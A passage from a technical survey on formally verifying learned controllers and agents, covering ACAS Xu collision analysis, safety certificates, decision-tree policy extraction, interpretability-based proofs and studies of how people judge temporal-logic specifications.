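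A verifier could instead produce a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. Suppose one branch of the search requires both x − y ≥ 1 and y − x ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. For any set of linear inequalities with no solution, multiplying each inequality by a suitable number and adding the results gives a similar contradiction. A complete proof lists the branches and the multipliers for each one. The checker only has to do the arithmetic exactly and confirm that the branches cover every case.

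Such proofs can be as long as the search that produced them. Several groups are working on programs that produce such proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every contestant as a longer-term goal.

### ACAS Xu over whole encounters

The ACAS Xu properties discussed so far concern one piece of advice at a time, but the system is meant to prevent collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether it does so over whole encounters.

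The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The two aircraft count as colliding if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small pieces.
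2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states for which they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.

In the second case, the method has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision. Checking the networks on every possible state would normally require a verifier. Bak and Tran avoided needing one by rounding positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks. Each piece then contains finitely many different inputs, and a program can run the networks on all of them. This works for networks of any size or type, as long as the number of inputs is small.

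Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid and about 1.27 million pieces. The search usually found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, a fast intruder approached from beyond the system's range, and the slower aircraft could not turn away in time. In another, the aircraft was moving clear of the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision without the networks' advice, which turned it back into danger.

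Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. With the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Below that range, at 964 feet per second, they again found a collision with the original networks. With both speeds fixed, at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, a proof took about a minute. Both proofs apply only to the version that rounds its inputs, and they check for collisions only once per second. Bak and Tran suggest that designers could build the rounding into the system, so that a proof would cover the version that flies.

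Katz and colleagues proved that the networks recommend a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The networks can still cause a collision through a sequence of turns.

### Why errors grow over time

Most closed-loop verification programs work forwards. They compute a region containing every state the agent can reach after one step, then repeat the computation from that region for the next step. If a region includes states the agent can't reach, the excess carries over to the next region.

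Suppose the delivery robot starts within 1 metre of its route, and at every step its controller outputs the correction −x/2, where x is the current deviation. The new deviation is x − x/2, half the old one. A program that bounds the two terms separately gives x a range of −1 to 1 and the correction a range of −½ to ½. It then adds these and computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the new deviation, when the correct range is −½ to ½. After ten steps, the robot is within a millimetre of its route, but the program's computed range extends almost 58 metres to either side.

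Better programs record how the correction depends on x, which removes the error in this example. For a neural network, they can usually only approximate this dependence, so some excess remains at each step. Marzari and colleagues report that the excess grows with the length of the run, and that keeping it small requires splitting the starting region into more and more pieces.

Published experiments usually cover small regions and short times. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four programs worked on 12 closed-loop verification problems. In one problem, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Its controller has five layers of 20 units and makes a decision every tenth of a second, so the check covers 50 decisions. In another, a vehicle must reach a target area within ten seconds, starting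 from a region only 0.05 units wide in each direction.

The competition also includes the system of nine networks, each with 100 ReLU units, that Akintunde and colleagues used in their bounded experiments. They found the loss of separation described earlier, which occurs after three seconds. A bounded check that finds no violation within three seconds does not rule out a later one.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

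A certificate can cover runs of any length by reducing the question to a single step. For safety, engineers use a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- If B is at least 0 in some state, it is still at least 0 in every state that can follow.

A run then starts with B at 0 or above and can never reach an unsafe state. "B is at least 0" is an invariant, like the one used to prove the delivery robot's hazard rule. Suppose the robot that halves its deviation starts within 1 metre of its route and the hazard begins 2 metres away. The function B(x) = 1 − |x| meets all three conditions, because a deviation of at most 1 metre becomes at most half a metre.

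A *Lyapunov function* V can similarly prove that an agent meets requirements such as returning to a route. V is never negative, is 0 only at the target, and decreases at every step until the agent gets there. If V falls by at least some fixed amount at every step outside a small area around the target, the agent must reach that area in finitely many steps. For the robot, V(x) = x² works because each step divides V by four.

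For a complicated agent, nobody may be able to write a suitable certificate function by hand, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as one. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states, and the function proves nothing if it fails at a state in between. A verifier therefore has to check the conditions at every state, using the policy, the environment model and the certificate together. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

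VNN-COMP 2025 included a set of 12 problems on learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The certificate met its conditions in six of them and failed in the other six. Only α,β-CROWN got all 12 right, and CORA gave one wrong answer. In another set, α,β-CROWN checked a stability certificate for a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. It proved 68 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

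These failures show why a learned certificate needs its own proof. But a failed certificate doesn't show that the agent is unsafe, because a different function might meet the conditions. Researchers can use the counterexample to train the certificate further and check it again.

### Agents with memory

Most verifiers assume that the policy depends only on the current input. Many learned policies also have a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Suppose the delivery robot must remember whether it has collected a permit. A check that allows every possible memory value may report that the robot could enter the locked room without a permit, but only because it includes memory values that no sequence of events could produce.

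Avoiding such false alarms requires knowing which memories can occur. Marzari and colleagues describe this as an open problem, because the set of possible memories depends on the policy and has a complicated structure. Existing methods either convert the memory into a finite number of states or assume that the environment's behaviour is known, and both require a lot of computation for large memories or long runs.

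Teams of agents add another difficulty. A verifier can check each robot in a warehouse separately, but two robots that obey their own rules may still block each other in an aisle. It is not yet clear when separate checks are enough to guarantee the behaviour of the whole team.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Probabilistic methods show that violations are rare, not that they never happen. The simplest is to run the agent n times on independently chosen situations. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1.5 million runs without a violation, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than about two runs per million.

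Such a statement requires no access to the network's weights, and the work needed to establish it does not depend on the network's size. But it depends on how the engineer chose the situations, and it leaves open whether violations exist. Both limitations matter for ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with random starting conditions. When the two aircraft flew at the same altitude throughout, batches averaged about 17 collisions. When their altitudes differed at first, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

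Any one of those batches was enough to show that collisions were rare among randomly chosen encounters, but the collisions that backward search found could happen every time the same conditions arose. Simulation also missed whole types of collision. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, no simulated collision occurred with the controller's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while backward search found one at 964.

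Random sampling is most informative when real situations arise in the same way as the simulated ones. It can be badly misleading when someone is trying to make the agent fail, or when the agent's own actions lead it into situations that the engineer rarely sampled.

Some methods combine sampling with bounds on the network. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding all the inputs on which a network gives unsafe advice, testing them on another aircraft controller. An exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which uses sound bounds, found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found about the same proportion in 0.3 seconds but wrongly counted some safe inputs as unsafe, with an error of 0.06%. An engineer looking for places to retrain the network might accept that error, but it would be a serious problem in a proof that no unsafe input exists.

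Mixing statistical guarantees with proofs can also cause confusion. NNV, one of the programs in VNN-COMP 2025, has a statistical method for larger networks. On the image classifiers with 100 categories, NNV returned "safe" for 190 of 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved safety for 100. With the small tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. The statistical method may explain these 19 answers, since a guarantee that holds with high probability still allows some errors.

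### The environment model

Closed-loop proofs and certificates all depend on a model of the environment. A simple model can still be useful, depending on whether the result is a counterexample or a proof. Bak and Tran's assumptions describe encounters that could happen, since intruders sometimes fly straight, so a collision under those assumptions is strong evidence against the system. A proof under the same assumptions would not cover an intruder that turns. By contrast, an over-approximate model's proofs are more reliable than its counterexamples.

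Cameras are especially hard to model. For the taxiing controller in VNN-COMP 2025, researchers trained a network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They connected this generator to the controller, so the combined network takes four numbers as input instead of an image. Six of the seven programs then answered all 60 questions. The results cover every image the generator can produce within the given limits, but not images with puddles or shadows that it cannot generate.

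Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of such models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

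Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no adequate model of the physical world is available for the dangers people most want to prevent. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only if the model is accurate and someone has measured the starting conditions well enough. A model can describe two aircraft with a few positions and speeds, but whether a new molecule will harm people depends on biology that nobody can simulate in enough detail, which is why drug developers still need clinical trials.

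Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a useful guarantee does not require a complete model of the world. Engineers in other fields also rely on imperfect models, and a model can include uncertainty about things its designers don't know.

This reply is convincing for agents with a narrow task and few ways to affect the world. A warehouse operator can control which obstacles a robot meets, measure how far it slips, and use a model with a generous margin for error. The reply is less convincing for an agent that talks to people or runs arbitrary software, because its possible effects would be hard even to list. Adding more uncertainty to the model would make it so permissive that it produced too many false alarms, the problem Seshia and colleagues raised about rush-hour traffic.

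In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list modelling the environment among the unsolved problems. Most methods they reviewed assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated, but real environments change and contain disturbances. Engineers can reduce the risk of relying on a proof that no longer applies by monitoring its assumptions while the agent runs. For example, if a proof assumes that intruding aircraft fly straight, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as one turns. The pilot then knows that the proof no longer applies, though possibly too late to avoid a collision.

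## Replacing or analysing a network to make proofs shorter

Researchers have tried two ways to make a learned policy easier to verify. One is to replace the neural network with a simpler policy, usually a decision tree, and verify that instead. The other is to keep the network and use an understanding of how it computes its answers to shorten the proof. Decision trees have led to complete closed-loop proofs for simple games, while the second approach has so far given useful bounds only for tiny networks and for single layers of a slightly larger one.

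### Copying a network into a decision tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error because their tests switch abruptly from one answer to another. A network's output changes gradually with its weights, so the training algorithm can work out which way to adjust them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then train a tree to imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the network's choice of action in each state and an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the network.

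1. Let the network control the agent, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses the action. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.
4. Train a tree on a sample of all the states recorded so far, drawing states with high weights more often.
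5. Let the new tree control the agent, record the states it visits, and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

Step 5 matters because a tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visits, and a tree trained only on the network's runs would have no examples of how to recover. Kohler and colleagues compared several ways of imitating networks and found that training a copy only on the network's runs was less effective than also running the copy.

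The weights matter because some mistakes lose far more reward than others. Bastani and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor, where the network goes left and turns down at one particular cell to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in every state it visits except that one, but collects nothing. A policy that always goes right reaches a reward only slightly smaller than T, but counting disagreements would rank it lower because it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

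On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. DAgger, an earlier algorithm without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes to do the same.

### Proving that a tree never loses at Pong

Bastani and colleagues proved their strongest result for a simplified version of Pong. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The player loses if the paddle misses the ball. Five numbers describe the state, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes. It kept the ball in play for all 250 time steps in each of 50 test games, as did the network it copied.

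To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to prove that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The ball always moves at least one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip to the bottom and back. If this invariant holds, the ball keeps returning forever, so checking 40 steps gives a guarantee for games of any length, just as checking one step does with a barrier function.

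The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree gives one fixed action for a box of states. The states therefore divide into finitely many regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues wrote 40 steps of the game as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for a run that starts in the upper half and does not return.

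Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The paddle then moves back and forth and may miss the ball. This problem had not appeared in fifty test games, all of which the tree played perfectly. The researchers examined the run and found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action. One fix added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. The other left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 then proved that the tree never loses with either fix. Each check took just under five seconds.

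Because the tree was readable, a person could repair it by adding one rule, without retraining. The proof was fast because the tree divides the states into a few boxes and does the same thing throughout each box. The proof did not require anyone to read the tree.

The proof also required an exact model of how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the real Atari game, so they could check only single decisions there. The Atari tree reads positions and velocities instead of pixels. Separate software must extract these numbers from the screen, and a proof about the tree does not cover errors in that software. The researchers consider both requirements reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a model of this kind.

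Another of their experiments shows that a policy can score perfectly in tests and still fail a stricter requirement. Their network for balancing a pole on a cart never let the pole fall, and neither did the tree VIPER made from it. But neither policy was *stable*. A stable policy brings the cart and pole back to the target position after a small disturbance. The researchers then had VIPER copy a classical controller designed for stability. This produced a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf, which they proved stable in 3.9 seconds using a Lyapunov function. The proof covers starting states in which every variable is within 0.03 of the target, and uses an approximation of the cart's physics.

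A simple policy can still be hard to check, as in the example of the robot that only goes forward through the forks. Replacing a network with a tree removes the difficulty caused by the network, but not by the specification or the environment.

### Comparing verification times

For the Atari game, Bastani and colleagues chose five random states and measured how far each could change before the policy chose a different action. For a tree, this only requires finding the nearest leaf with a different action, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

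This comparison exaggerates the advantage of trees today. Newer verification programs are much faster than Reluplex, as the results on ACAS Xu show. The comparison also used a separate network that Bastani and colleagues trained on the same seven numbers that the tree uses, not the image-reading network that the tree had copied. The times for trees and networks come from different software.

Comparing two trees avoids these problems. The same program took 36 to 40 seconds per state on DAgger's 7,967-node tree, roughly 13 times as long as on the other tree, which is about a tenth the size.

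Kohler and colleagues made a similar comparison between networks. For each task they generated 500 random queries, each specifying a range of states and a range of actions. A verifier then checked whether the policy ever chose one of those actions in one of those states. For a simulated spacecraft, it might check whether the policy ever pushes downward when the craft is close to the ground. As proxies for interpretability, they used the time a policy takes to compute one action and the policy's size when written out as a plain program. By both measures, verification time rose steeply as networks became less interpretable.

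They timed only ReLU networks, so the experiment cannot show whether trees are faster to verify. The largest networks were 16 × 16, far smaller than the ACAS Xu controllers. The published times also cover only queries with no violation. This makes sense for measuring how long a proof takes, but a search that finds a violation can stop early, so the times do not show how long an average query takes. Random queries may also differ from those an engineer would ask, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem.

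Both experiments support the claim that a smaller policy is faster to verify than a larger one of the same kind. The complexity results for single decisions are better evidence than these experiments that trees are easier to verify than networks.

### What a simpler policy costs

Trees imitate some networks well and others badly. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Four of their results show the range:

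| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better than the network at landing the spacecraft, perhaps because the network had overfitted. The two robot trees lost about half the reward, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the limit on leaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the running robot reached 96% of their network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. Their network was also weaker, with a reward of 4,189.

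Ringer and Tokic then tried to shrink the trees. Their method counts how often the agent uses each node, removes the least-used nodes in batches, and runs the smaller tree to measure its reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it. On a version of the spacecraft task, the original tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's reward. Trees with 116 leaves earned 52%, but those with 32 leaves earned 78%. Results varied widely between episodes, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

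Removing rarely used nodes is risky if the tree has to meet a safety specification. A node that handles a rare emergency may be needed for safety even if removing it leaves the average reward unchanged. Ringer and Tokic guard against removing rarely used nodes that are important for reward, but this does not protect nodes that matter only for safety. An engineer would have to verify the tree again after pruning, which is at least easier for a small tree.

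Another solution is to search directly for a good small tree instead of imitating the network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the best unrestricted policy may be too complicated for a small tree to copy, even if some quite different policy is simple and nearly as good. They also found that VIPER uses part of a small tree on states that the finished tree never visits. Their method searches for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward, and can prove that no better tree of that size exists. Trees with seven decision nodes came close to the best possible reward in 8 of 13 small environments. Trees that reproduced the unrestricted policy were orders of magnitude larger.

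This method needs a complete table of states and transition probabilities, and its running time can grow exponentially, so it suits the delivery robot better than a walking robot. Kohler and colleagues found no simple policy that could solve the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables. They also found that small networks tended to do better on classic control tasks and trees on Atari games, so no type of policy was best everywhere.

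### When a proof about a copy covers the original

If the network stays in control and the tree serves only as an explanation, a proof about the tree applies to the network only where someone has established how closely the two agree.

In Pong, Z3 found a counterexample in the tree that did not occur with the original network, so an engineer using the tree as an explanation would have reported a fault that the network did not have. Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network has other faults. The opposite mistake, in which the tree passes every check but the network loses, would be more dangerous.

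A bound on the difference between the two policies can solve this problem. Suppose a simple policy for the delivery robot outputs the correction −x/2, where x is the robot's distance from its route, and a verifier has proved that the network's correction is within δ of this. After one step, the robot's distance from the route is at most |x|/2 + δ. If the robot starts within 1 metre of the route and δ is at most 0.5, it always stays within 1 metre and avoids a hazard 2 metres from the route. Proving that the robot returns to the route needs a smaller δ, because this bound only shows that the distance eventually falls to about 2δ.

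If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a verifier can instead check the network one decision at a time, going through the tree leaf by leaf to find every action the network takes in each leaf's box of states. The closed-loop check can then allow both actions where the network sometimes differs from the tree. The result covers the network, though the check may include runs the network would never produce. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves and three possible actions, so this would need at most 770 single-decision checks on a network with the same seven inputs.

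Explanations can fall far short of such agreement and still look sensible. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, recorded the actions of trained agents and used a program to find short logical rules to explain them. In one task, two robots fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. One rule is that a robot carrying nothing should move forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. The rules matched the robot's actual action about 8% of the time early in training, rising to almost 30% at the end.

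Agreement was higher for picking up and putting down shelves than for movement, where several sequences of turns can lead to the same place. Even 30% may overstate the agreement, because the rules can recommend several actions at once and the measure counts a match if the robot's action is among them. Veronese and colleagues use the rules to study how agents learn, not to control the robots, so there is no figure for how much performance would be lost by using the rules for control. A proof that these rules never cause a collision would reveal little about the robots, because their actions so often differ from the ones the rules recommend.

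### Stand-ins for parts of a language model

The same problem arises for *mechanistic interpretability*, which aims to explain how a network computes its output by studying its internal workings. Individual units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce either the numbers inside one layer or the calculation that part of the layer performs. The second network uses "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers label each feature with a description of the texts that activate it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call these second networks interpretable replacement networks and test whether their features stay the same when a sentence changes but keeps its meaning.

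The most active features often changed when a sentence was reworded. In one example, the top features for a sentence about growing a pathogen described pathogens. After the researchers replaced words with synonyms, the top features described workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on them might have approved a dangerous request. In one replacement network for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, roughly 8 or 9 of the top 20 features in the worst-affected layer stayed the same when a single word was changed, and about two did when the whole sentence was rephrased. For a comparable network for Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 15 and 10.

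Such a change does not prove that the replacement network is wrong, because the new wording may have affected the language model itself. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to compute a limit on the difference between each layer and its replacement. This limit holds throughout a region of internal states around a sentence and its variants.

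For an early layer of GPT-2, the limit was below 1 for each of the layer's numbers. This is not a small error, because swapping in synonyms changes the model's own numbers by similar amounts. The limit grew in later layers, but so did the largest differences that the researchers found by searching, so the growth was not just due to an imprecise verifier. Taking the verifier's bounds into account when training the replacement network reduced the limit by about 90% for one layer. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place.

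These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet follow a region of possible inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate region at each layer. Their goal for future work is a proof that connects the layers.

### Using knowledge of a network to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of a network to prove something about that network. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers also tested the approach on 604 transformers that read lists of other lengths.

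They began by working out how the transformers find the largest number. The attention layer gives each number a weight that grows exponentially with its size, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the list contains a 50 and a 40, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as the 40. But if it contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only slightly more than half the total weight.

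The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. The most direct runs the transformer on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Another relies on the output depending very little on the order of the numbers. It also uses a property of attention that guarantees the transformer is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists. These simpler lists contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the list 7, 12, 50, 30, they combine 50 and 30 with copies of either 7 or 12, but not both. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

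The shortest proofs use the whole explanation, including the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. The table gives average results for the 151 transformers.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Run only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
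| The same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step addresses a problem with bounding parts of a calculation separately. Suppose a proof requires the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately is fast, but may use different values of y for f and g. If g depends mostly on y, the proof can add g's average over z to f before minimising, then account for the small remainder. This uses the same y for f and the main part of g, and it doubled the proven accuracy.

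A mistake in the explanation cannot make these proofs false, because they assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value. A poor explanation only leads to a low bound. A replacement network does not have this protection unless someone bounds its error. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this kind of proof for testing explanations, because a good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be higher for transformers that matched the explanation more closely.

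The results concern average accuracy, a weaker requirement than compliance on every run. With a bound of 95.3%, the network could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists. If one wrong answer would violate the specification, only a bound of 100% would be enough, and among these strategies only running the network on every list computes the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because they could not run every list at greater lengths.

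### Why small errors block shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further but failed because of accumulating errors. The table of attention weights is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern, that larger numbers get more weight, is about 620 times as strong as anything else in the product. Replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error, but computing the product takes time. They tried to save that time by simplifying each matrix separately, but then had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

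Closed-loop verification has the same difficulty, and better programs reduce it by tracking how one quantity depends on another. There may be no known relationship of this kind among the leftover errors in a trained network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't add up in practice. They suggest that future work could estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. Such an estimate might work on larger networks, but it would not rule out a violation.

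Researchers also had to write these proofs by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a network that represents all the layers of a model with a single set of features. A procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof could in principle work for any model that has a crosscoder. The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories.

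The proof moves through the model one layer at a time. If ε is the error bound after one layer and the next layer can stretch differences by a factor of up to K, the new bound is

K · ε + (the error added by the new layer).

If each layer has a K of 10, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 100 after four layers, even if those layers add no errors of their own. The method gave meaningful bounds within individual layers of the story-writing model but not for the whole model.

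Part of the error in each layer arises because the proof considers only the strongest feature affecting each unit, even when several features affect it. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total effect on a unit. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's overall error in describing the model by about 20%. The bounds for the whole model remained vacuous, and the procedure is not yet practical for large models, according to the paper. An earlier study cited in the paper had more success with small networks trained to carry out operations from group theory, where a more detailed explanation led to a tighter bound without a longer proof.

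## How well people judge agents from specifications and explanations

A proof cannot establish that a specification matches what people want, so people have to judge this themselves, usually by reading the specification. In experiments, they have often failed to notice that a short list of rules allows a robot to lose a simple game. Yet many researchers assume that readers can judge specifications accurately, because every symbol in a temporal-logic formula has an exact meaning.

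### A specification to check

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked people to check specifications for a game on a grid. The example below is new but follows their rules and wording.

A blue robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one cell of a stationary red player. Diagonal neighbours count as within one cell. At each step, the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays where it is.

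| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | X = 4 | X = 5 | X = 6 | X = 7 | X = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 4 | | | | | | | | |
| Y = 3 | | | | | | | | |
| Y = 2 | | | | | | | | |
| Y = 1 | blue | | | | red | | | goal |

The robot may follow any route that satisfies both of these rules:

- EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 8 AND Y = 1)
- ALWAYS from time 0 to time 20 (X < 4 OR X > 6 OR Y > 2)

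The specification is *valid* if every run that satisfies it wins, and *invalid* otherwise. Which is it?

The specification looks valid but is not, because its ALWAYS rule stops applying after time 20. Until then, the rule excludes exactly the cells within one cell of the red player, which are those in columns 4 to 6 of the bottom two rows. If the robot goes up twice, right seven times and down twice, it satisfies both rules and wins after 11 steps. But it could also go to the third column, wait there until time 20, and then drive straight through the red player to the goal, arriving at time 25. This run satisfies both rules and loses. Changing the 20 to 30 would make the specification valid.

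A reader who looks for a winning run finds one almost immediately and may stop there. To confirm that a specification is valid, the reader has to be sure that no losing run satisfies it. With up to five choices at each of 30 steps, there can be as many as 5³⁰ runs, or about 9 × 10²⁰. That is too many to check one at a time, so the reader needs an argument that covers them all, such as an invariant.

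### Formulas, English text and trees

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a similar task. They recruited volunteers from the general public and invited formal methods researchers. In the game, a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications chosen at random from a set of 60. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plan that satisfied it let blue lose.

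Participants saw the STL specifications as formulas, as decision trees, or as English text with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented.

On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

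The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. That text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols cannot be the whole problem. The researchers also detected no effect of length or nesting, but they saw a slight tendency towards more errors on complex specifications, and all the specifications they tested were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

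Participants' accuracy depended heavily on whether the specification was valid. They were right more often than not when it was, but wrong more often than not when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one, which is an easy mistake to make in the example above. Rejecting a good specification wastes time, but accepting a bad one is worse for safety because it lets a dangerous agent through, possibly with a proof that it complies.

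Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, too small to be useful. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). A project manager who trusted the most confident reviewer would therefore gain little protection against a faulty specification.

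Siu and colleagues also examined the evidence behind claims that temporal logic is interpretable. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that used "temporal logic" alongside words such as "interpretable" or "explainable", and found 25 that claimed people could understand formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach. None built those findings into its method, and none tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. A search of one database will have missed some papers, but such tests were evidently rare.

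### Asking people to produce example runs

Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The researchers wrote the logical operators as English words, as in the example above.

One group simply answered, while the other two first had to draw routes on the map. They had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a runtime monitor checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification. After three failed attempts, participants in that group could give up and guess, but the researchers counted the guess as wrong.

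| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing runs took nearly twice as long, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The analysis excluded four people who had thought aloud during the task and eight who had stopped making an effort, leaving only 13 to 15 people in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

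The rise in accuracy from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024 does not show progress. Participants chose between three possible answers in 2023 and two in 2024, so random guessing would have given 33% and 50%. They did about 12 points better than guessing in 2023 and 15 points better in 2024. The specifications and participants also differed, and leaving out people who had stopped trying probably raised the 2024 figure.

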